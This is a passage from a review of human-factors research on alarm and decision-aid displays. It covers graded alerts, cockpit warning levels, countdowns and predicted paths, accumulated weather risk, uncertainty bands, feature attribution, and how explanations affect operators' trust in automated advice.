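| Ordinary | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two alert levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
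| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three alert levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

People made the fewest wrong decisions with three alert levels and the most with the ordinary alarm. The whole gain came from fewer unnecessary repairs. Neither the number of faulty containers they missed nor their performance on the ordering task differed significantly between the alarms.

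The payment scheme explains much of this. A missed fault and an unnecessary repair each cost two points, so the threshold for acting was 2/(2 + 2), or 50%, and people were right to ignore a yellow alert with an 18% or 29% chance of being correct. If a miss had cost 50 times as much as an unnecessary repair, people should have acted on every signal in the table, and a colour that led them to ignore some would have done harm. In the first Berlin experiment, for example, if people ignored true and false alerts alike, they would have missed about 9 detected faults with the ordinary alarm and 10 with the graded one.

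The people with three alert levels also treated yellow almost like green. Wiczorek and colleagues suggested that these people might have done just as well with an ordinary alarm and a higher threshold. The Berlin laboratory later tested this with 59 people. People missed fewer faults with an ordinary alarm whose alerts were right 69% of the time than with either graded alarm or an ordinary alarm with a lower threshold. The stricter alarm detected fewer faults, but people followed it almost every time. A designer may still hesitate to copy it, because a regulator or court could blame the designer for a hazard that the system had evidence of but did not report.

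#### Where grading failed to help

Wickens and Colcombe also compared two-state alerts with three-state (graded) alerts, and found no general benefit from the extra level. At the higher threshold, tracking error was about 7% greater with the graded alert, and the harm was worst when the alert used colour instead of a voice. At the lower threshold, pilots responded more slowly to the coloured graded alert when tracking was difficult. Colcombe's dissertation likewise found that graded alerts did not offset the drawbacks of a lower threshold.

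Their middle alert level may have been part of the problem. It marked aircraft predicted to pass three or four miles away, on either side of the three-mile limit. A pilot who heard "traffic, traffic" knew the case was close but still had to work out whether the aircraft would pass inside or outside the limit. By contrast, the Berlin volunteers who could not check a container only had to decide whether to repair it.

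In the newest experiment, reported in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026), 18 graduate students had nine seconds per X-ray image to look for knives, guns and other forbidden items in bags. The ordinary aid labelled each bag "Danger" or "Safe", and the graded one added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for doubtful cases. The students were split into three groups of six, whose aids were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time respectively.

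At 70% and 80% reliability, the two formats did not differ significantly. At 90%, people did significantly worse with the graded aid. Their average d′ was 1.87, while the aid alone would have scored 2.56, so they must have overruled much of its correct advice. The doubtful labels may have encouraged them to second-guess an aid that was better than they were, although only 16 of every 100 bags had such a label. The group had only six people, so the result needs repeating before a designer relies on it. In interviews, people with the 70% aid wanted more information even if it slowed them down, while those with the 90% aid were willing to follow its advice.

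Grading therefore seems most useful when the operator can respond differently to a weak alert, such as by checking it, and has time to do so. When the only choice is whether to act, a graded alarm leaves the operator to work out under pressure how likely the event must be to justify acting. The designer can work out that threshold in advance and set a single alert to sound there.

### Warning, caution and advisory

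Airliner cockpits already have graded alerts, but the grades mean something else. A US regulation for large aircraft, in force in its present form since 2011, defines three levels (FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) gives the text):

| Level | Crew must know | Crew must respond | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Soon afterwards | Amber or yellow |
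| Advisory | Not necessarily at once | Possibly, later | Any except red or green |

These levels are defined by urgency, regardless of probability. A terrain warning is red even if most terrain warnings on that route have been false, because a crew that waits to confirm the danger may hit the ground. A failed pump gets an amber caution, even when the failure is certain, because the crew can finish a turn before dealing with it.

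Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the guidance on meeting the regulation, ranks "time-critical" warnings, such as those for wind shear and ground proximity, above all others. Each of these hazards should have its own voice message or tone, plus a visual alert in each pilot's main field of view, because a general alarm tone and a flashing light would leave the pilot to look for the cause. When a caution comes before a time-critical warning, as with TCAS, the guidance recommends a consistent form for both.

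The regulation requires designers to minimise the effects of false alarms and nuisance alerts, but it does not set a maximum false alarm rate. Nuisance alerts are those that a system gives when it is working as intended but that tell the crew nothing useful, such as the ground-proximity alerts as Flight 1549 descended to the river. The crew must be able to silence a faulty alert, but not by reflex, and the cockpit must then show clearly that the alert is off. Under the guidance, pulling a circuit breaker cannot be the main way to silence an alert.

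Using colour to show likelihood in a cockpit alert is a problem because pilots already read colour as urgency. In the Berlin experiments amber meant "possibly faulty", but to a pilot it means "deal with this soon". A crew would take an amber terrain alert to mean that they had time, when the designer meant only that the system was unsure. The regulation also limits the use of red, amber and yellow for anything other than alerts. Likelihood would need a separate code, such as a word or a short bar beside the message, but crews would have little time to read it during the most urgent warnings.

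At least one experimental system ranked alerts by both urgency and certainty. *Integrating Critical Information on Flight Deck Displays* (Ververs, Dorneich and colleagues, 2002) describes a Honeywell design for hazards outside the aircraft. It classed an alert as time-critical if the crew had to respond within 60 seconds, tactical if the threat was one to ten minutes away, and strategic if it was more distant and uncertain. A distant problem that was certain, such as broken equipment at the destination, moved up to tactical. A threat less than a minute away kept its top ranking even if it was uncertain, which is consistent with weighing misses against false alarms when a miss could be fatal. Twelve professional pilots flew with the system, but the experiment compared display layouts and hazard categories, so it did not test whether ranking by certainty helped.

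## Trends, time to a limit and accumulated risk

An alert that sounds only when a value reaches its limit can come too late. Trujillo (1994), in *Effects of Historical and Predictive Information on Ability of Transport Pilot*, gives the example of Eastern Airlines flight 855, whose three engines were all leaking oil because of missing seals. The crew shut down one engine after its low-oil alert. The oil in the other two then fell for 15 to 20 minutes before their alerts sounded, by which time it was too late to save those engines. The gauges had shown the fall, but someone had to notice it and work out where it was heading.

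Trend information does some of that work for the operator. The running confidence display in the icing experiment was one example, although it tracked the aid's certainty and not the state of the aircraft. These are the main kinds:

| Kind | Example | What the operator would otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Past value | A mark where the needle was 5 seconds ago | Remember the earlier reading |
| Predicted value | A mark where the needle will be in 5 seconds | Judge how fast the value is changing and project it a little way forward |
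| Countdown | "Limit in 1:20" | Judge the rate, allow for changes in it and divide it into the remaining distance |
| Predicted path | A line showing the next five minutes of flight | Combine speed, wind and autopilot settings |
| Accumulated risk | 27% chance of meeting a storm on this route | Combine the risks of every part of the route |

The first two leave most of the extrapolation to the operator. A pilot who knows where the needle will be in five seconds still has to work out when it will reach the red.

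### Why a five-second prediction did not help

Trujillo tested displays of past and predicted values with 18 airline pilots, who had flown 7,000 hours on average. Each pilot watched a dial for 5 or 10 seconds and then estimated, to the nearest 10 seconds, when the needle would reach an alert range. The standard dial showed only the current value. The history dial added a mark for the value 5 seconds earlier, and the predictive dial added one for the value 5 seconds later. The predictive mark was always exactly right, although the pilots didn't know that. The needle always stopped 50 units short of the alert range, which it would have reached 20 to 80 seconds later.

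| | Average error |
|---|---|
| Standard dial | 18 s |
| History dial | 21 s |
| Predictive dial | 20 s |
| Value changing at a constant rate | 13 s |
| Value slowing down | 19 s |
| Value speeding up, then slowing down | 26 s |

Pilots liked the predictive dial best and felt more confident with it, but both marks made their estimates slightly worse. The choice of dial accounted for less than 1% of the variation in error size, while the shape of the change accounted for about 17%. Watching for 10 seconds instead of 5 made pilots answer faster but no more accurately.

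The method the pilots described explains much of this. Most said they judged the gap between the needle and the mark, worked out how many of those gaps would fit into the remaining distance, and multiplied that number by five seconds. They then added some time if the needle seemed to be slowing.

Suppose that a value follows the curve 75 + 10√t, where t is the time in seconds. After 25 seconds it stands at 125, and the limit is 175. The predictive mark shows the value at 30 seconds, which is 129.8, so the gap is 4.8 units. The pilots' method gives:

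50 ÷ 4.77 × 5 = 52 seconds

But the curve reaches 175 only when √t = 10, at 100 seconds, so the true answer is 75 seconds. The pilot would have to add 23 seconds by feel. In the experiment, pilots added more time for curves that slowed down, but not enough.

Many pilots asked for a longer prediction, of about 10 seconds. On this curve, a 10-second prediction would improve the straight-line answer only from 52 to 55 seconds, and even a 30-second prediction would improve it only to 62 seconds.

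An error in this direction is fairly safe, because the pilot expects the alert too early. If the change is speeding up, the same method overestimates the time left. A value following 100 + 0.01t² also reaches 125 after 50 seconds, but the mark indicates 48 seconds remaining when the true figure is 37. Trujillo didn't test a value whose change was still speeding up when the pilots had to answer.

Curvature can't fully explain why the marks didn't help, because they didn't help with constant rates either, where the straight-line method is correct. Small misreadings probably matter too. If the true gap is 5 units, the limit is 50 seconds away, but a pilot who reads the gap as 4 units would calculate 63 seconds, and one who reads it as 6 would calculate 42. On Trujillo's dial, one unit was only about one degree of arc. Trujillo also suggests that the marks distracted pilots, or that pilots were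 used to the standard dial and judged it by eye without doing arithmetic.

### Giving the time directly

A countdown saves operators from having to work out how long they have before a value reaches a limit. *Predictive Information* (Trujillo, Bruneau and Press, 2008) tested one with six private pilots and six non-pilots. Participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a simulated fuel system, engine and heat exchanger for a fault. When they found one, they followed a checklist to correct it. In some runs, the display gave no prediction. In others, it showed the time until the value would reach its alert range, for example "1:20", either on the gauge or at the end of an alert message.

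People noticed the fault after 33 seconds on average with a countdown and 64 seconds without one, and they started the checklist about 30 seconds sooner with the countdown. The faults took between 39 and 199 seconds to reach the alert range, so a person who took the average 64 seconds would have noticed the fastest fault only after it had reached that range.

Having a countdown mattered much more than where it appeared. People remembered the time remaining better when it was on the gauge, probably because they saw a single number beside the part it referred to. The message was slightly better for diagnosis, because it named the fault and so pointed to the right checklist. Participants rated the two positions almost equally useful (73 out of 100 for the gauge and 76 for the message). A designer could reasonably use both, with the message to attract attention and the gauge to show whether the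 correction is working.

Some of the benefit may have come from an earlier warning. Any number that appears on a quiet screen shows that something is wrong. The experiment had no condition that gave an early warning without the time remaining, so it can't show how much people used the countdown itself.

A more serious limitation is that every prediction was accurate. If the display showed one minute, the value reached its alert range in one minute unless someone intervened. Real faults are less regular. Suppose a tank is leaking 5 litres a second and can lose 400 litres before it reaches its limit, so the countdown starts at 1:20. After 20 seconds the hole widens and the leak doubles. The tank now has 300 litres to lose at 10 litres a second, so the countdown drops from 1:00 to 0:30. A crew that had just begun a 50-second procedure would no longer have time to finish it. The experiment shows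 how useful a correct countdown is, but it did not test how people respond to one that jumps.

### Showing where the aircraft will go

Some forecasts are too complicated to show as a single number. An airliner's path during a descent depends on its speed, the wind, the flaps and a set of autopilot rules that the pilots can't see. NASA built a display that combines these and draws the next five minutes of flight as a green line, beside the magenta line of the planned route. Green circles mark the points where the autopilot will change mode. The green line shows the predicted path if the pilots change nothing, and it updates as soon as they do.

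Etherington, Kramer and colleagues, in *Increasing Pilot's Understanding of Future Automation State*, tested a predictive display with ten airline crews in a full-motion simulator. One situation shows why a prediction can be better than a current reading. The crew planned to descend at about 290 knots and slow to 250 just before a point that the aircraft had to cross at 11,000 feet. The controller then told them to slow down early. A jet can't easily slow and descend at the same time, so the aircraft first descended at a shallow angle, which left it above the planned path. The ordinary display projected this shallow angle forward, making it look as if the aircraft would cross the point too high.

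The aircraft would rejoin the planned path by itself once it had slowed down, because at idle power it descends more steeply at 250 knots than at 290. Every crew using the ordinary display put out the speed brakes, panels on the wings that add drag, but the green line let pilots see that they didn't need to. Avoiding the brakes saved 500 pounds of fuel on a descent of only 8,000 feet, although the experimenters had not designed the study to measure fuel.

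Pilots rated the display just over 6 out of 7 for acceptability, but many forgot about it when their workload rose and went back to using the speed brakes. Etherington and colleagues expect training and daily use to fix this. The problem still matters to designers of time-critical displays, because a forecast that pilots consult only when they have time to spare won't help them when they are busy and need it most.

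An alert based on the forecast would be harder to forget. *Analysis of Pilot Feedback Regarding the Use of State Awareness Technologies* (Evans, Young and colleagues) describes a related NASA study in which 11 crews flew more than 220 simulated flights between November 2015 and January 2016. The study included the green line and a system that warned of future energy problems, such as arriving too high and too fast to land. The warning appeared as a message and as a marked point on the line.

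Pilots gave the line a usability score equivalent to an A− and the predictive warnings a C. With the warnings, the pilot flying reported a higher workload and lower situation awareness than on the same flights with ordinary displays. The pilot monitoring the instruments reported a lower workload and higher situation awareness. These are self-ratings from a small number of paired flights, and the differences between the two roles were not statistically significant.

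The predictions behind the warnings were often wrong, and the crews had no settled procedure for responding to them. Pilots complained that too many indications were wrong for them to judge the idea fairly. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well an accurate warning would work, but it suggests that a forecast needs to be more reliable to justify an alert than a line on a map, because a pilot can easily ignore a doubtful line but has to deal with an interruption.

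*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes a similar display for controllers working with an automated planner. It would show every aircraft's predicted path, the points where the planner intends to issue instructions, and alerts with suggested solutions. The planner's reasoning would stay hidden until a controller opened it. The developers have built prototypes but have not yet tested them with controllers.

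### Judging traffic by time instead of distance

The farther of two approaching aircraft may arrive first, even though the nearer one looks more dangerous. An aircraft 3 nautical miles from the collision point at 240 knots reaches it in 45 seconds, while one 2 nautical miles away at 120 knots takes 60 seconds.

When people judge which of two objects will arrive first, they tend to choose the nearer one, a tendency researchers call the distance bias. *Mitigating Biases in Time-To-Contact Judgments with General Aviation Cockpit Displays* (Pankok, 2013) reviews earlier experiments in which people could compare distances and compare speeds but struggled to combine them. Time to contact is distance divided by speed, which is hard to calculate mentally while both are changing. Distance is also visible at a glance on a traffic display, but people have to judge speed from movement.

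Pankok asked 14 private and commercial pilots to fly a simulated light aircraft straight and level while watching a traffic display. Each scenario showed two aircraft on collision courses, and the pilot had to touch the one that would arrive first. On some displays, an aircraft's symbol began to blink or turned yellow when the aircraft was 40 seconds from collision. Some displays also showed the aircraft's speed as a number from that point.

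When the nearer aircraft was also the first to arrive, pilots made one mistake in 672 attempts. When the farther aircraft would arrive first, they chose correctly 88% of the time with plain symbols and 96% of the time when the symbol blinked or changed colour. Blinking and colour change worked about equally well. Both also shortened response times and reduced the share of pilots' glances that went to the traffic display from 58% to 47% or 48%.

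Speed labels didn't significantly improve accuracy. Like the five-second mark on Trujillo's dial, they gave pilots only part of the information they needed, and pilots still had to divide distance by speed to get the time to collision. A label appeared only when an aircraft was within 40 seconds of collision, but pilots may have found this cue harder to notice than a blinking or yellow symbol.

The task also made the cue unusually easy to use, because the screen showed exactly two aircraft, both were certain to collide, and the first symbol to change was always the right answer. In busy airspace, several symbols might blink at once, and some of those aircraft would turn away. A designer could then show the seconds remaining beside each symbol, or mark only the most urgent one. TCAS already bases its alerts mainly on time. Depending on altitude, it gives the first advisory 20 to 48 seconds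 before the closest approach and the command to climb or descend 15 to 35 seconds before it.

### Small risks that add up

A pilot flying past a line of storms may face a small risk on each part of the route and a large one over the whole of it. If each part carries a risk p and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one encounter in n parts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of the six parts carries a 5% chance of an encounter, the pilot has a 26.5% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95⁶). A pilot who looks at one part at a time sees only 5% and may never consider turning back.

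The result depends heavily on whether the six risks are independent. If a single storm would block either all six parts of the route or none, the total risk is 5%. If at most one part can be blocked, it is 30%. Storm cells move and grow together, so software has to model them jointly, and a crew can't work out the total by multiplying the separate probabilities.

The figure should also cover only the risk still ahead. After three safe parts, the chance of an encounter in the remaining three is 14.3%, however dangerous the first three were. If the crew is considering turning back, the display should also give the risk of the return route, because that route may pass the same storms.

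*Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions (FRREED)* (Parmar, 2020) cites a simulator study in which pilots failed to revise their flight plan about a third of the time when weather hazards appeared. Radar images in light aircraft can also be 14 minutes old, and pilots tend to treat them as current. In that time, a storm moving at 30 knots travels 7 nautical miles, about a third of the 20-mile distance that the FAA recommends keeping from hazardous weather.

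Parmar and Thomas (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, tested whether an accumulated risk figure would help. They analysed the decisions of 324 university students, who looked at radar images of real storms with a flight path drawn on top. The students either judged whether one route was safe or chose the safer of two, then rated their confidence. Three of the four groups also saw the tool's estimate of the probability that the route would come within 20 miles of hazardous weather in the next 45 minutes. The tool's accuracy differed between these groups. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

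| Tool | The tool's score | The students' score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.24 |
| As accurate as current forecasts | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Probably the best achievable soon | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Beyond foreseeable technology | 0.04 | 0.14 |

Without the tool, students did barely better than chance. The tool's probabilities helped, and more accurate ones helped more, but the gain at today's accuracy was small. All three groups did worse than the tool they were using. When judging a single route, a student could have matched the tool's score exactly by calling the route safe whenever the tool's risk estimate was below 50% and taking their confidence directly from the tool.

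Old information also seemed to make decisions worse. In the second half of the experiment, students made four decisions in a row about each storm but saw the moving radar pictures only before the first. Their decisions got steadily worse, probably because their idea of the storm's movement was going out of date. Parmar and Thomas had expected the decisions to improve as each storm developed.

Half of the routes in the experiment ran into hazardous weather, far more than a pilot would normally meet. The researchers generated the probabilities from the known outcomes rather than from a weather model. A real model would make errors in clusters, such as missing a whole class of fast-growing storms, and the students had no chance to learn such patterns. The experiment supports giving people the total instead of leaving them to add up the parts, but it can't show how much a real forecast would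 help a trained pilot.

### Showing that a forecast gets less certain

A prediction is usually less certain the further ahead it looks, and the uncertainty may grow unevenly. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) measured this for software that predicts the paths of cars. The uncertainty was small at first and then grew much faster, spanning several orders of magnitude over the forecast. A line of constant thickness would therefore make its far end look much more reliable than it is. NASA's designers stopped the green line at five minutes for this reason. Designers could also draw a band that widens with time, although people sometimes take a widening band to mean that the hazard itself is growing.

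Fygenson and colleagues cite earlier experiments with the same power-cut task, in which people acted more cautiously when the chart showed a 95% band than when it showed a narrower 50% band. The participants seem to have followed a simple rule of cutting the power whenever the band crossed the wind limit.

A designer can take advantage of that rule. If the errors are symmetrical, a 50% band leaves a 25% chance that the wind will be above its upper edge, and a 95% band leaves 2.5%. To make the edge touch the limit just when the operator should act, the band has to cover:

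Coverage = 1 − 2 × (probability at which acting becomes worthwhile)

In the power-cut task, acting was worthwhile above 35%, so the ideal band would cover only 30% of outcomes. For a hazard where a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is about 2% and the band should cover 96%. This calculation applies to a single moment. The chance that the wind will pass the limit at some point in the next hour is higher than at any single moment, because the risk accumulates. The software should therefore calculate the band from the highest value expected over the whole period.

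People don't reliably adjust for the label on an uncertainty band. In research on charts of COVID-19 forecasts, Padilla found that people still had high trust in bands labelled 50% and even 25%. Their predictions were most likely to differ from the actual trend when they saw 95% bands. An operator in a hurry is even less likely to consider what the label means, so the designer should choose a width that suits the decision and use it throughout the display.

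Showing several possible paths instead of a band also carries a risk, because people may not weigh the paths equally. Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025), in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, found that people gave more weight to the worst forecast than to the best when the forecasts were evenly spread. When most forecasts clustered near one end, people sometimes dismissed the outlier. On a storm map, the outlier could be the only path that crosses the aircraft's route.

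Displaying uncertainty can also make people less sure of their decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), expert users were significantly less confident when a forecast was shown with its uncertainty, and adding the forecast's past performance did not significantly restore their confidence. Lower confidence may be appropriate when a forecast is doubtful, and these users had no deadline. But an operator with only seconds to act loses needed time by hesitating.

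For a countdown, a single cautious number may be enough. If the leaking tank from the earlier example has 400 litres to lose, and the estimated leak rate of 5 litres a second could be wrong by 25% either way, the limit is between 64 and 107 seconds away. The range extends further above the central estimate of 80 seconds than below it because the time is the volume divided by the leak rate. A crew deciding whether to start a 70-second procedure mainly needs the lower figure, and "at least 1:04" takes no longer to read than "1:20".

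## Showing the factors behind the advice

A crew that reads "at least 1:04" on a countdown may want to know what the figure is based on. The display can show facts about the situation, such as a leak in the left tank or a 25-knot crosswind on the runway. It can also show how the software weighed its inputs, for example that the crosswind lowered the chance of landing on runway 13 by 20 percentage points.

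A pilot can compare a 25-knot crosswind with the tower's report, so the fact is useful even to someone who distrusts the software. The 20 points describe the model and can't be checked in flight, so they mainly help an engineer or investigator who wants to know why it produced a particular answer.

### How feature attribution divides up a prediction

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for a model's output. One widely used version, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Suppose a monitor uses a patient's current blood pressure, and whether the patient is receiving a drug that raises it, to predict the chance that the pressure will soon be too low.

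| What the model is given | Predicted chance of low pressure |
|---|---|
| Neither input (the average patient) | 20% |
| Current pressure only | 50% |
| Drug only | 30% |
| Both | 70% |

Adding the current pressure first raises the prediction by 30 points, and adding it after the drug raises it by 40. SHAP averages the two and assigns the pressure 35 points. The drug adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so it gets 15. Adding both shares to the starting value of 20 gives the full prediction of 70.

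A doctor could easily misread the drug's 15 points, because the drug raises blood pressure. The model associates it with a drop in pressure because anaesthetists give it to patients whose pressure is already falling. An anaesthetist who read "+15" as meaning that the drug was causing the problem, and stopped it, could cause the predicted drop. The attribution describes the model correctly but does not show what would happen if someone changed the input.

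Engineers can at least test whether an attribution matches the model. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, describe such a test for software that detects attacks on drone networks. They swap the inputs that have the largest shares for other realistic values and measure how far the predicted probability falls. A large fall confirms that the model relied on those inputs. The drug in the example could pass this test, so passing it is not evidence that an input causes the predicted outcome.

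### Two NASA studies with airline pilots

NASA's Emergency Landing Planner ranks runways for an aircraft in trouble by estimating the risk of the flight there, the approach and the landing. In an earlier simulator study, many pilots preferred long runways even when shorter ones had better weather and wind, and those who chose a worse option for its length tended to crash. Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, tested whether explaining the planner's assessments would change how pilots used it. A later NASA study tested a flight planner built on the same algorithm. Both studies used 12 commercial pilots and three levels of explanation:

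| Level | What the pilots saw |
|---|---|
| Basic | Airport and runway details, with access to the weather and other data the planner used |
| Probability | The same, plus the chance of landing at the first attempt, such as 55% |
| Reasons | The same, plus reasons for the rating of each phase of flight, such as too much crosswind for a safe landing |

Ho and colleagues explained in training that a 34% chance did not mean a 66% chance of crashing, because a pilot who misses the first approach can usually go around and try again.

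The pilots worked through six diversions on slides, with no time limit. They rated the safety of each landing option, ranked the options, and filled in questionnaires on trust, confidence and workload. Their trust was significantly higher with the display that gave reasons than with the basic display, and their safety ratings were closer to the planner's. Workload and confidence did not differ significantly. All 12 preferred the display with reasons, and one said it helped them catch something they would otherwise have missed.

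In three of the six scenarios, however, the planner lacked a fact that the pilots had. In one, a passenger needed medical help, but the planner did not account for hospitals. The next table shows how closely the pilots' rankings followed the planner's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| | Basic | Probability | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner had the relevant facts | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
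| Planner lacked a key fact | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

In the second row, lower agreement is better because the pilots should have departed from the planner's ranking. They agreed with it most when they saw its reasons. Ho and colleagues suspected that the explanations were too convincing, but the differences in that row were not statistically significant, and pilots may simply have disagreed about how much the extra fact mattered.

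If the effect is real, it is probably because every reason on the screen was true. The runway was long and the wind was light, but the list left out the passenger. An accurate explanation could therefore make incomplete advice look complete.

#### Six aircraft to land in a hurry

The later study, *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* by Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, added time pressure. The pilots worked at a ground station, and each was responsible for six aircraft at a time. In each of six "all land" scenarios, each pilot had to find a landing site for every aircraft. The planner's best option had an 80–100% chance of success for three of the aircraft and a 40–65% chance for the other three.

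Trust again rose with the level of explanation. Computer logs also showed whether pilots checked the weather report or approach chart behind a recommendation, whether they looked into other airports, and whether they accepted the advice. They checked 62–65% of recommendations with the basic display but only 28–44% with the two fuller ones. Their interest in other airports depended on the risk:

| Share of cases in which pilots looked into other airports | Basic | Probability | Reasons |
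|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |

Almost all of the change came with the probability. Adding the reasons had little further effect on what pilots did, although their average trust was highest with that display. According to the paper's abstract, agreement with the planner also rose with transparency, but the results section shows no significant effect. Pilots accepted most of the advice at every level of transparency.

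In the high-risk cases, pilots seemed to believe that the probability was poor but not that the planner had found the best option, so they looked for a better one, even though the planner had calculated that none existed. Showing the second-best runway's probability beside the best one's might have saved them the search.

More trust and less checking are improvements only if operators still reject wrong advice, which this study could not test. The planner always recommended its own best option, and Sadler and colleagues describe no deliberately wrong recommendations. Suppose that 5 in every 100 recommendations for low-risk aircraft were bad, and that pilots caught the bad ones only by checking. About 1.9 bad diversions per 100 recommendations would get through at the basic display's 62% rate of checking, and 3.5 at 31%, roughly the rate with the fuller displays. The time saved might still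 justify the extra bad diversions when five other aircraft are waiting, but trust scores can't show whether it does.

### What happens when some of the advice is wrong

A research group at the University of Western Australia has tested this directly. In its experiments, people choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. They compare arrival time, fuel use and how easily others could detect each vehicle, and allow for conditions such as rain. An aid recommends one vehicle. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which the aid was right 80% of the time.

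The basic display showed the weight the aid gave each criterion. The fuller display also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each criterion, the adjustments it had made for conditions, and the resulting scores. When the aid was wrong, it had missed a condition or miscalculated its effect. These errors appeared in the fuller display as a missing symbol or an incorrect number, so a careful reader could have caught them.

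People accepted more correct recommendations with the fuller display but did not catch more wrong ones. In the first experiment, 73 students accepted 92% of the correct recommendations with the fuller display and 88% with the basic one. They rejected somewhat fewer wrong recommendations with the fuller display, but the difference was not significant. A second experiment with 88 students also found more correct acceptances and no significant change in rejections, and correct decisions were faster.

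Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six of the group's experiments. On average, the fuller display made decisions faster and more accurate, lowered workload and raised trust. Accuracy improved because people accepted more good advice, but they did not get significantly better at rejecting bad advice. They also became more inclined to agree with the aid in general.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In 100 missions with an aid that is right 80% of the time, a four-point rise in correct acceptances produces 3.2 more correct decisions. If both kinds of error do equal harm, accepting an extra 16% of the 20 wrong recommendations would cancel the gain. If accepting wrong advice does five times as much harm as rejecting good advice, an extra 3.2% would cancel it. Each student saw only ten wrong recommendations with each display, so the experiments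 could easily have missed a change that small.

#### Less time, and less help

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave people either 25 or 12 seconds per decision in the same kind of task. With 12 seconds, people used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. The fuller display improved accuracy, trust and usability overall, but it did not offset the harm from the shorter deadline. Because the experimenters set the decision time, the study can't show whether the fuller display would have sped people up or slowed them down.

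In later work from the group, *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues separated the explanation from the recommendation. They found that a recommendation made decisions faster and more accurate. People seemed to examine the extra information more closely when they had no recommendation, but the information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. If a designer tries to avoid overreliance by showing the factors without the advice, people may study the factors more closely but make no better decisions.

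In another of the group's experiments, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a fuller explanation improved accuracy, speed and workload. A label showing whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident did not improve accuracy, but two broad labels are a much weaker test of displaying system confidence than the continuously updated display in McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment.

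In the two 2025 experiments, people could call up the explanation for some of the missions. They were no more accurate on these missions than with either fixed display. They chose the fuller display 39% and 43% of the time, more often for missions that looked difficult, and about a fifth of them never used it. Workload was higher in the first experiment, perhaps because choosing a display is itself a decision.

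#### Why the experiments disagree

Not all studies agree with the Australian results. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* includes studies in which transparency improved both the acceptance of correct proposals and the rejection of wrong ones. In contrast, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, found that a panel showing the software's state and reasons raised the workload of 24 US Army aviators and worsened their understanding of the situation. The aviators tracked a target, watched warning lights, managed fuel and answered radio calls at the same time, while the software either offered to take over some of the work or took it over without asking. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding such information by default and showing it on demand or in selected phases of flight.

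That study concerned the handover of tasks, so it is only indirect evidence about advice. A likely reason for the difference is that the Australian bar charts replaced arithmetic students would otherwise have done, whereas the Army panel gave extra information about the software's behaviour to people who already had four things to do.

Explanations also add little when the operator can already judge the case. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people looked for a hostile ship and diagnosed what it was doing. They processed the software's reasons but became no more accurate. People who picked out the right ship identified its behaviour correctly 93% of the time, so explanations may have had little room to help. By contrast, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty*, an experiment on diagnosing spacecraft faults, found that the fullest explanations were particularly effective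 when the diagnosis was uncertain.

### The Hypotension Prediction Index

Anaesthetists already use a commercial display that pairs a prediction with the measurements that contribute to it. The Hypotension Prediction Index, from Edwards Lifesciences, gives a score from 0 to 100 for the risk that a patient's blood pressure will become dangerously low. The monitor sounds an alert when the score reaches 85, and if the score stays there for 40 seconds, a pop-up suggests that the anaesthetist intervene (Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues, 2025, *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*).

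The score does not indicate which treatment to give. For that, the anaesthetist turns to measurements from the same system:

| Measurement | What it helps the anaesthetist judge |
|---|---|
| Variation in the volume pumped with each beat | Whether more fluid is likely to help |
| How steeply the pressure rises during a beat | How strongly the heart is contracting |
| Resistance of the blood vessels | Whether the vessels have relaxed too much |
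| Dynamic arterial elastance | Whether pressure is likely to rise if the heart pumps more blood |

These facts about the patient help the anaesthetist choose a treatment, because low blood pressure from lost blood needs a different treatment from low blood pressure caused by relaxed vessels. An attribution for the same alert, which gives each input's share of the score, might show only that the pressure was already low.

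#### Does the score add anything to blood pressure?

Critics argue that the index largely mirrors the current blood pressure, and that biased data selection inflated its results in earlier tests. Rellum and colleagues compared the index with simple pressure alarms in recordings from 91 patients at one Dutch hospital. They defined low pressure as a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg for at least a minute. They counted an alert as correct only if it stayed on until the pressure fell that low.

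| Alert | Average warning | Alerts that were correct | Events missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 or above | 2.4 min | 31% | 1.1% |
| Index at 85 or above for 40 seconds | 2.6 min | 56% | 1.1% |
| Pressure below 72 mmHg | 2.2 min | 27% | 0.8% |
| Pressure below 75 mmHg | 3.5 min | 20% | 3.0% |

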